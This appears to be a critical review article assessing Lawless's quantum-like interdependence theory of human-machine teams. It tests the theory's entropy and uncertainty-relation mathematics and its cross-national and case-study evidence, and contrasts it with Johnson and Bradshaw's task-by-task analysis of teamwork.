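In *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, Lawless (2020) presented the theory as work in progress and listed three similarities between teams and quantum systems: bistability; a measurement problem, in which observing one side of an interdependent pair makes the other less certain; and non-factorability, meaning that nobody can split a team's performance into separate contributions.

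For non-factorability Lawless drew on the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who observed that complete knowledge of two entangled particles as a whole need not include complete knowledge of each. The equation for it is subadditivity, the rule that the entropy of a whole is never more than the sum of the entropies of its parts:

S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

S is Von Neumann's entropy. Lawless contrasted this with an inequality taken from Shannon's theory, in which the whole has at least as much entropy as either part:

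H(A,B) ≥ H(A), H(B)

The systems theorist Roger Conant had used Shannon's theory to argue that organisations should keep interdependence low, and Lawless wanted a theory that supported the opposite advice.

The paper also proposed "decision advantage", a measure of who is winning a debate. It is a ratio of torques, τ<sub>output</sub>/τ<sub>input</sub>, which became τ<sub>A</sub>/τ<sub>B</sub> for rival teams in 2023. Torque here stands for how forcefully a speaker turns the audience's thinking, but Lawless gives no way to measure it.

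### Two coins and an entangled pair

Textbook mathematics is enough to check the derivation, and the objections below are based on that mathematics, not on published criticism. Examples using two coins and a pair of quantum bits show what subadditivity can and cannot establish. All values are in bits.

| System | Each part alone | Sum of the parts | The whole | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
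| Two independent fair coins | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two fair coins that always match | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An entangled pair of quantum bits | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two independent coins have four equally likely outcomes, while two coins that always match have only two. The entangled pair is in one exactly known joint state, but measuring either half alone gives a random result.

All three systems obey subadditivity. The matching coins are classical, and they too have less entropy together than the sum of their separate entropies. They also support the theory's starting point, because each looks like any other fair coin and only someone who watches both will notice the link. So a team can be more than a list of its members in ordinary probability too. Only the entangled pair has less entropy as a whole than one of its parts has alone, which is impossible in a classical system. The theory would need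 evidence of this kind to justify replacing Shannon's entropy, and subadditivity does not provide it.

Classical systems obey both of the inequalities that Lawless contrasts, so the inequalities cannot be used to distinguish interdependent teams from collections of individuals. This undermines the 2017 chapter's proposal that a robot assistant should take control when a team's joint entropy exceeds the contributions of its members. If "contributions" means the sum of the members' entropies, the joint entropy never exceeds it and the robot never takes control. If it means each member's entropy separately, an ordinary team's joint entropy exceeds it nearly all the time, and the robot would hardly ever give control back.

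Low joint entropy is not a sign of quality, since two clocks that are both an hour slow agree perfectly. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023) wrote in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* that subadditivity validates the psychologist Kurt Lewin's claim that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. But subadditivity concerns uncertainty, and a team can have less uncertainty without achieving more.

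### One degree of freedom is not one state

One degree of freedom also does not imply zero entropy, because entropy depends on how many states a system can be in. A train has one degree of freedom, since it can only move along its track, but it may be at any of a thousand places. Suppose that three people always follow a shared plan with eight equally likely versions. They move as one unit, but their entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. It would be zero only if they had a single plan and never changed it, and then they could not adapt to an emergency.

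Lawless could answer that the zero applies to the team's structure, not its work. That distinction is reasonable, but it needs a rule for telling the two apart.

### The trade-off

The Fourier relation itself is sound. If a signal's energy is spread over time in a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the energy of its transform is spread over frequency with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second. If the 5 becomes 10, the 0.1 becomes 0.05. The product is exactly 1/2 in both cases, which is the lower limit, and signals of any other shape give a larger product. An illustration in the 2017 chapter shows a Gaussian with a spread of 5.0 turning into one with a spread of about 0.33, which gives a product of about 1.65. Either the illustration is wrong or it uses units in which the limit is not 1/2.

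The relation holds because both spreads describe the same signal. Lawless and Sofge define σ<sub>Interpretations</sub> as the spread of the Fourier transform of the team's skill over time. Calculating that transform requires only the record of skill. It separates slow changes in skill from fast ones and contains no information about what team members believe.

The operators do not support the argument either. If A and B are matrices of finite size, the diagonal entries of AB − BA always add up to zero, so [A, B] = iC cannot hold for a nonzero constant C. That relation requires a system with infinitely many states, such as the position of a particle, whereas a bistable belief has only two. In a two-state quantum system, one quantity can be perfectly certain while the spread of the other stays finite.

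Even if the limit applied to teams, it would concern spreads, not averages. σ<sub>MEP</sub> describes how much a team's output varies. A bakery that makes 100 loaves every day has a spread of zero, while one that makes 80 loaves on some days and none on others has a large spread and a lower average. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a team with a perfectly steady structure will have extremely unpredictable output, which is not a reason to prefer that structure.

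A lower limit also constrains a team in only one direction. If σ<sub>LEP</sub> is 0.1, σ<sub>MEP</sub> must be at least 5. If σ<sub>LEP</sub> grows to 5, σ<sub>MEP</sub> can fall to 0.1, but it can also stay at 5 or rise to 50. The formula therefore does not imply that a badly structured team produces little.

The remaining idea is an ordinary budget. A team that has 100 hours a week and spends 30 of them on quarrels and coordination has 70 left for its task. If it eliminated those 30, it would have 100 for the task, not an infinite number. This is probably what the theory gets right, and in prose Lawless often describes it as a finite supply of energy that a team can spend on its structure or its work.

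### What would count as structural entropy?

In the 2023 paper, Lawless and colleagues describe structural entropy in words. It depends on how a team is arranged, who belongs to it, and how smoothly its members work together and settle their problems. To calculate it, an observer would need a list of the structure's possible states and the share of time the structure spends in each.

One possible way to measure a team's structural entropy is to look at who does what. The 2017 chapter discusses a measure by the roboticist Tucker Balch that gives 0 for three members who act as one unit and 1.584 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 3) for three independent ones. Lawless's standard example of a good team is a restaurant with a cook, a waiter and a cashier. Sorting these three by role would give them the highest score, although according to the theory a good team has low structural entropy.

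In *A Network Science Approach to Entropy and Training*, written for the 2015 symposium, Moskowitz, Lawless and colleagues looked at communication instead. They derived a measure of team "efficiency" from Shannon information and related it to the pattern of links in a network. This measure is closer to something a researcher could calculate, but it relies on the version of entropy that Lawless wanted to abandon.

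The 2023 paper also compares a team to a hurricane, since the most powerful storms have the tightest structure around the smallest eye. A hurricane's entropy is thermodynamic and involves heat and temperature, but a person at a desk gives off roughly 100 watts of heat whether or not the team gets along. The paper mentions a pilot study in which a volunteer put out twice as much energy when reading a script angrily as when reading it calmly, but measuring one person's voice reveals little about a team's structure.

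The theory also risks being circular. According to Lawless and colleagues, a fall in entropy is the only way to know that a team has chosen a new member well. If researchers infer that fall from better results, low structural entropy will accompany high output by definition. A fair test would measure the structure before the results were known.

### "Quantum-like", not quantum

Lawless and colleagues say that they borrow from quantum mechanics where they can to develop a quantum-like model, not a quantum one. This answers the objection that people are not particles. Some psychologists similarly use quantum probability without assuming anything quantum about the brain, for example to model survey answers that change with the order of the questions. The 2023 paper notes that its operators could represent such order effects, which a pollster could check by counting answers, but it uses the operators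 to derive the trade-off instead.

The reply does not repair the derivation, because a borrowed theorem still depends on its assumptions. The authors also say they are aware of concerns about "complementarity", the physicist Niels Bohr's principle that a full account can require descriptions that exclude one another. They say they are unsure what these concerns imply for their model.

### What changed from 2022 to 2025

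Lawless and Sofge (2022), in *Interdependence*, replaced the lower limit with an approximate equality:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C

The 2023 paper kept this form. It closes one gap, because one uncertainty must now shrink when the other grows. But the form does not follow in general from Fourier analysis or from the operators, so it has become a hypothesis about teams that needs a measured value of C. Without such a value, the authors use it to advise that a spy should be an exemplary colleague, to avoid disturbing the team's structure, and that an attacker has found a weak spot when the opponent's structural entropy rises or its output falls. Both suggestions are sensible without quantum mechanics.

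Ira Moskowitz, a mathematician at the Naval Research Laboratory and a co-author of the 2023 paper, took a more conventional approach. *A Cost Metric for Team Efficiency* (Moskowitz, 2022) models a team's progress as a Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time. Skill is the drift, or steady movement in one direction, and interdependence is the inverse of the diffusion, or random movement. The paper then uses a Riemannian metric, which measures distance on a curved surface, to measure cost when a team has to make the best decision. Moskowitz reports that the factors interact subtly, with results that seem counterintuitive at first.

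A textbook formula for this kind of process shows how such results can arise, though it is not necessarily the one Moskowitz had in mind. Let the team start midway between a right and a wrong answer, each at distance *a*, with drift μ and jitter of variance σ². The chance of reaching the right answer first is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2μa/σ²</sup>)

With a = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the team has a 73% chance of reaching the right answer. Halving the variance raises this to 88%. But if the team drifts towards the wrong answer, at μ = −0.5, halving the variance lowers its chance from 27% to 12%. In this model, interdependence helps teams that drift towards the right answer and harms those that drift towards the wrong one, whereas Lawless generally treats more interdependence as an advantage. Researchers could estimate some of the model's quantities from a team's decisions.

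Lawless's own papers moved further towards physics. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human-AI Teams* (Lawless, 2025) invokes Noether's theorem, which links each continuous symmetry in the laws of nature to a conserved quantity, such as energy. The paper treats mutual dependence as a symmetry, and a debate in which every claim has a counterclaim as a balance that lasts until a vote breaks it. However, Noether's theorem applies to systems with known equations of motion, and no such equations are known for committees.

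The same paper states subadditivity for Shannon's entropy alongside Von Neumann's, which concedes that the inequality is not peculiar to quantum systems. It then assumes something much stronger, that the joint entropy of an interdependent pair is zero:

S(ρ<sub>AB</sub>) = 0

Here ρ<sub>AB</sub> is the joint state of the two members. Even in physics, entanglement does not guarantee that the joint state has zero entropy, because a noisy entangled pair has some. If a team of people had zero entropy, the team as a whole would be perfectly predictable. Oddly, every member would be too, because a full record of what a team did includes what each member did. The trade-off in this version is again an inequality, ΔLEP × ΔMEP ≥ 1. The limit is twice that of 2017, and neither number is based on a measurement.

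Lawless (2025), in *Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science*, now blames the difficulty of studying teams on the data. He argues that observations of a team are "independent and identically distributed" and so cannot recreate the interdependence they came from, much as a film consists of still frames. But observations that are independent of one another can each record things that depend on each other. If someone tosses the matching coins 1,000 times, the 1,000 observations are independent, and every one shows the coins agreeing. The frames of a film, by contrast, are not independent, since each closely resembles the one before.

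Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, extend the argument to language models. They reason that a tensor product cannot represent an interdependent team and that generative AI relies on tensors. In computing, however, a tensor is an array of numbers. A table with 1/2 for two heads, 1/2 for two tails and 0 for the mixed results is a tensor, and it exactly represents the link between the matching coins.

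Even if the inside of a team is hidden, researchers can still study its output. Lawless proposes doing this by counting the results of successful interactions and examining unexpected failures. He also looks for the benefits of interdependence in indirect measures, such as national figures for innovation and corruption.

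## Systems engineering, the evidence for the theory, and what followed (2020–2026)

For the last two symposia of the series, the organisers turned to systems engineering, the discipline of designing, testing and maintaining complex systems as wholes throughout their lives. They invited members of the International Council on Systems Engineering to a meeting at Stanford on 23–25 March 2020. In the call, *AI Welcomes Systems Engineering*, they also asked for help from law, ethics and the social sciences.

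Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, AAAI offered the organisers an online meeting on the original dates or a replacement meeting near Washington in the autumn, and they accepted both. The autumn meeting also moved online. Each meeting drew slightly over 100 participants, more than the organisers had expected at Stanford, according to the book that followed, *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2021).

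The main reason for inviting systems engineers was safety, which they regard as a property of a whole system rather than of its parts. A car can have a working pedestrian detector and working brakes and still be dangerous because of a delay between them, as the Uber crash showed. The editors' own example is the International Space Station, where an upgrade to one module could affect the others. The engineers said they knew little about human teams and hoped to learn from social scientists.

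AAAI's call for the 2021 symposium, also online, focused on feedback. One program may combine sensor data into a picture of a situation, a second may search the picture for patterns, and a person may act on the result, which changes what the sensors record. For example, if a program sends more patrols to a district with many reported incidents, the patrols will probably report more incidents there, which seems to confirm the program's choice. Testing each program separately would not reveal this problem.

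### The two books of 2021

One chapter of *Systems Engineering and Artificial Intelligence* lists an AI system, "Charlie", among its authors. Four employees of Aptima, a company in Massachusetts, wrote it with Charlie, which they had built and had already presented at a workshop and on a panel. They argue that people will work better with such systems if they recognise them as contributors. Lawless and colleagues call the chapter one of the first, if not the first, with an AI coauthor. The credit does not show how much Charlie contributed to the ideas, and a program cannot be held accountable for errors in a text. Springer Nature, the book's publisher, cited accountability when it ruled out language models as authors of research papers in 2023.

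Niloofar Shadab, Aditya Kulkarni and Alejandro Salado of Virginia Tech examine the more practical problem of verifying systems that keep learning. Engineers usually verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will stay much the same throughout its life. This assumption fails for a system that keeps learning, so a test it passed in January may be weak evidence of how it will behave in June.

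In another chapter, Eugene Santos of Dartmouth College and four colleagues describe experiments with actual human-machine teams. They trained a classifier to infer a team's attributes, such as how well its members fit together, from its behaviour. Their results suggest that the predictions reflect what the teams did, but they tested their own method, not Lawless's equations.

The second book, *Engineering Artificially Intelligent Systems*, includes a rival account of interdependence by Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Their account is easier to judge when compared with the evidence Lawless offers.

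### What the evidence consists of

| Claim | Data | Reported result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil firms in less free economies are overstaffed | Exxon and Sinopec, within a larger set of firms | 15.5 employees against 124.6 for the same output | Comparison across firms |
| Less free countries have oversized militaries | 12 countries | r = −0.78 | Correlation across nations |
| Redundancy goes with corruption | 22 countries | R² = 0.926 | Regression across nations |
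| Education helps innovation | 19 Middle Eastern and North African countries and Israel | "Significant" | Correlation across nations |
| Israel's output of patents fits the theory | 13 yearly figures | r = 0.53 | Correlation within one nation |
| Classroom knowledge does not win air combat | US Air Force pilots of single-seat jets | No association with exam results | Regression across individuals |
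| The best scientific teams are the most interdependent | About 500 teams | Direction only | Comparison of human teams |
| Majority rule works better than consensus | Two citizens' boards | 8 waste tanks closed against 0 | Case study read after the event |

None of these studies tests a human-machine team, and none measures the entropy of a team's structure.

### Redundant staff and corruption

Lawless considers people redundant if they exceed the minimum needed to do a job, such as a tenth player on a baseball field. *The Physics of Teams* (Lawless, 2017) applies this idea to oil companies. By Lawless's figures, Exxon had about 82,000 employees and produced 5.3 million barrels a day, while Sinopec, a Chinese state company, had about 548,000 and produced 4.4 million. Exxon therefore had about 15.5 employees per thousand barrels a day, and Sinopec had about 124.6. In a regression across oil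 firms, those in freer economies also had fewer workers per barrel.

The gap is large, but it does not show that seven in eight of Sinopec's workers are redundant. Sinopec also runs refineries, chemical plants and a huge network of filling stations, and lower wages make it sensible to use more labour. To measure redundancy, a researcher would have to identify which employees could leave without reducing output.

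The paper then treats each country's armed forces as a team. In a pilot study of 12 countries, chosen for convenience, militaries were smaller relative to the economy where economic freedom was greater. The sample included North Korea and Cuba, and it was too small to separate the effect of economic freedom from those of wealth, conscription or a hostile neighbour.

The main study covered 22 countries and produced the most impressive figure in the whole body of evidence, an R² of 0.926. It means that one measure accounts for almost 93% of the variation in another. However, the way Lawless built the two measures would produce a high figure almost regardless of the facts. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

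D(Q‖P) = Σ Q<sub>i</sub> ln(Q<sub>i</sub> / P<sub>i</sub>)

Lawless calculated each country's term in this sum twice, both times using the country's share of a military measure as P<sub>i</sub>. Q<sub>i</sub> was the country's share of all the economic freedom scores in the first calculation and its share of the corruption scores in the second.

Suppose a country has 5% of the freedom total, 4% of the corruption total and 0.5% of the military total. Its two terms are 0.05 × ln 10 = 0.115 and 0.04 × ln 8 = 0.083. A second country has the same freedom and corruption scores but only 0.05% of the military total, so its terms are 0.230 and 0.175. Both terms have roughly doubled, although freedom and corruption are unchanged. The military shares in the sample differ enormously, so the two sets of results would be correlated even if freedom and corruption were unrelated.

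The military measure is a country's rank in military power, where 1 is the strongest, divided by population and then by GDP per head. This is the same as dividing the rank by GDP, so a poor country with a weak army gets a high score for "redundancy". Lawless's 2019 article describes the finding as one about the number of military personnel, but only the pilot used that number. The worked example for China gives 2.183 divided by 8.1 as 0.370, but the correct result is 0.27.

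The link between freedom and corruption is also partly built into the measures. Lawless took his corruption scores from Transparency International, and the Heritage Foundation used Transparency International's corruption figures at the time to calculate part of its freedom index, which he also used.

### The dispute over team size

Lawless used these studies to challenge a 2015 US National Academies report on scientific teams, which had called the best team size an open question. According to Lawless, the report also assumed that "more hands make light work". Lawless argued that the best team is the smallest one that can solve the problem, because extra members reduce interdependence.

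This answer is nearly true by definition. If a redundant member is someone the job does not need, a team without redundant members will look more efficient. It is hard to know beforehand how few members a job needs. A copilot seems redundant on every flight where the captain stays well, and Johnson and Bradshaw use this example to argue that some of the value of teamwork appears only when things go wrong. Lawless and colleagues themselves warn that an optimised system should not give up resilience.

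A direct test would give the same task to teams of different sizes and include some unexpected failures. Comparing Exxon with Sinopec cannot do this, so the Academies still seem right to call the question open. Despite the disagreement, Nancy Cooke, who co-edited the Academies' report, wrote a chapter with Lawless for the 2021 book. The chapter discusses the research needed before AI could replace a human teammate.

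### Patents, pilots and scientists

In the study of education, Lawless used a country's average schooling as a proxy for the intelligence of its teams and its patents as a measure of their output. Countries with more schooling had more patents, while those with more perceived corruption had fewer. Lawless reports the relation with schooling as significant but gives no coefficient in the 2019 account. Richer countries can afford both schools and laboratories, and Israel, with its large technology industry, could account for much of the pattern by itself. National averages also don't show how any team worked.

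The 2017 volume's correlation of 0.53 for Israeli patents comes from only 13 yearly figures. The usual confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.84. Even that range is too narrow if the figures follow a trend, because any two quantities that grow over the same years will correlate.

The fighter-pilot study is older, from 2001. Air Force educators paid for it, expecting to learn that classroom study of air combat helped pilots win. Exam results were not associated with wins and losses, but the amount of specialised training in combat manoeuvres did predict who won. The educators disliked this and repeated the study with questions loaded in favour of education, and Lawless again found no support for their view. Finding the same result despite the loaded questions counts in the study's favour, although the 2019 account omits the number of pilots and the size of the effects.

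Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, considers the last two results together. Education helped with patents but not with air combat, so Lawless concludes that mental and physical skills are "orthogonal", or independent, and that teams combine them. A simpler explanation is that people get better at what they practise. The two studies also differ in almost everything else, since one compares countries and the other compares individuals who each flew alone.

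In a 2015 talk, Jonathon Cummings of Duke University presented the evidence closest to the theory's subject, findings on about 500 scientific teams funded by the National Science Foundation. The more disciplines a team combined, the less productive it tended to be, but the best teams were highly interdependent. This result does not require quantum mathematics and supports the ordinary claim that close cooperation helps. Success could also lead to cooperation, because members have more reason to work together when a project is going well.

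### The nuclear waste boards

Lawless's longest case study concerns the US Department of Energy's clean-up of nuclear weapons sites, where boards of local citizens advise the department. The board at Hanford, in Washington State, seeks consensus, while the board at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina decides by majority vote. By 2019 Savannah River had closed eight tanks of high-level waste and filled 4,200 canisters with waste turned into glass, while Hanford had done neither. Lawless concludes that open argument followed by a vote leads to better decisions than a rule that lets a few members block the rest.

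This has some independent support. Bradbury and Branch evaluated the department's nine boards and found personal attacks at Hanford and a "sense of family" at Savannah River. In Japan, Lawless's colleagues divided students into consensus and majority groups to discuss a waste repository. The majority groups looked for solutions, while the consensus groups looked for problems. This study came closest to an experiment, although it measured what students said about an imaginary decision.

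The comparison of the sites is much weaker. Nobody assigned the voting rules at random, although Lawless calls it a natural experiment, and the boards only give advice. The sites also have different wastes, plants and contractors. One pair of figures exaggerates the contrast because the units differ. Lawless lists 11,000 drums of another type of waste remaining at Hanford and 750 cubic metres at Savannah River. If these are standard drums, they hold about 2,300 cubic metres, roughly three times the Savannah River amount.

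The history of Savannah River also complicates the argument, because tank closures there stalled for almost seven years even though the board voted by majority throughout. The delay followed a lawsuit and a new law, and during it the department exchanged plans and questions with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In November 2011 state regulators complained publicly that the department was about to miss a legal deadline, the board demanded action, and the agencies quickly agreed. They may have been responding to the board's pressure, the deadline, or both.

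Lawless models this episode as an electrical circuit in which the two agencies push information back and forth and the public supplies the resistance, R. With the other quantities set to 1, the equation is

f² + Rf + 1 = 0

An imaginary solution for *f* means endless oscillation, and a negative one means the disturbance dies away. R = 0 gives the seven-year stalemate. R = 2 gives −1, which Lawless calls a compromise, and R = 3 gives about −0.4 and −2.6, which stands for the swift decision of 2011. Lawless chose these values without measuring anything. Strong public pressure also delays the decision in this model, when it should speed it up. The solution closer to zero, −0.4, determines how long such a circuit takes to settle, so it settles more slowly at R = 3 than at R = 2.

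*Exploring the Interdependence Theory of Complementarity with Case Studies* (Lawless, 2021) adds cases that do involve people and machines. BMW raised production with mixed teams of workers and robots, while Tesla had to replace many of its robots with people and later improved the robots' vision. Lawless gives Tesla's quota as 5,000 cars a quarter and its later output as over 80,000. But the widely reported target was 5,000 a week, or 65,000 a quarter, so the increase was much smaller than these figures suggest. The cases, which include the Uber crash, illustrate the theory but cannot test it, because Lawless chose and interpreted them after the outcomes were known.

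### Interdependence task by task

Johnson and Bradshaw begin with the work instead of physics. For them, teamwork requires tasks that make people or machines depend on one another, and an intention to work together. Opponents in a match are interdependent but are not a team. Lawless, by contrast, treats the prosecution and the defence in a trial as a kind of team. Johnson and Bradshaw then ask, for each task, what the members need from one another, and they group the answers under three headings:

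- Observability: can the others see a member's state and progress?
- Predictability: can they tell what it will do next?
- Directability: can they change what it does?

A firefighter and a robot might search a two-storey building together. While the robot covers the ground floor, the firefighter needs to observe which rooms it has finished, so the designer adds a live map. To avoid searching the same rooms as the firefighter, the robot needs to predict when the firefighter will go upstairs, so the designer adds a button for announcing the move. If smoke appears in the stairwell, the firefighter has to be able to direct the robot there, so the robot must accept new orders during a search. The analysis has produced three requirements that an engineer can build and test.

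It can also show where automation would do harm. In work on disaster robots, Johnson and colleagues found that automating a robot's grasp hid details the operator needed to correct small errors. A separate analysis of unmanned surveillance for US Marines identified five missing feedback loops that left the Marines with extra work.

The two approaches lead to different advice about the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017 after its crew unintentionally transferred control of the steering. Lawless suggests that a ship with the authority to intervene might have prevented the collision. A task-by-task analysis would start with whether everyone on the bridge could see who was steering. Making that visible is much easier than building a machine that can judge when its crew has failed.

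Johnson and Bradshaw's method has limits too. It depends on the analyst's judgement, so two analysts may list different tasks and needs. It does not produce a single score for a team or determine how large the team should be. Much of its support comes from applications by its inventors and from reinterpreting other researchers' experiments, not from trials that compare designs made with and without it. Lawless's theory is meant to provide an overall score but gives engineers no way to calculate it, so Johnson and Bradshaw's method is more useful for designing an actual team.

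### After 2021

Lawless, Mittu and Sofge continued the symposia with new partners. "Putting AI in the Critical Loop", held in March 2022, covered assured trust and autonomy in human-machine teams, and "Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems", held in March 2024, covered people and AI systems that adapt to each other. Both led to further edited books. In a February 2025 editorial, Lawless and Moskowitz again cited Cummings's research on scientific teams and were still asking how to generalise from human teams to human-machine teams.
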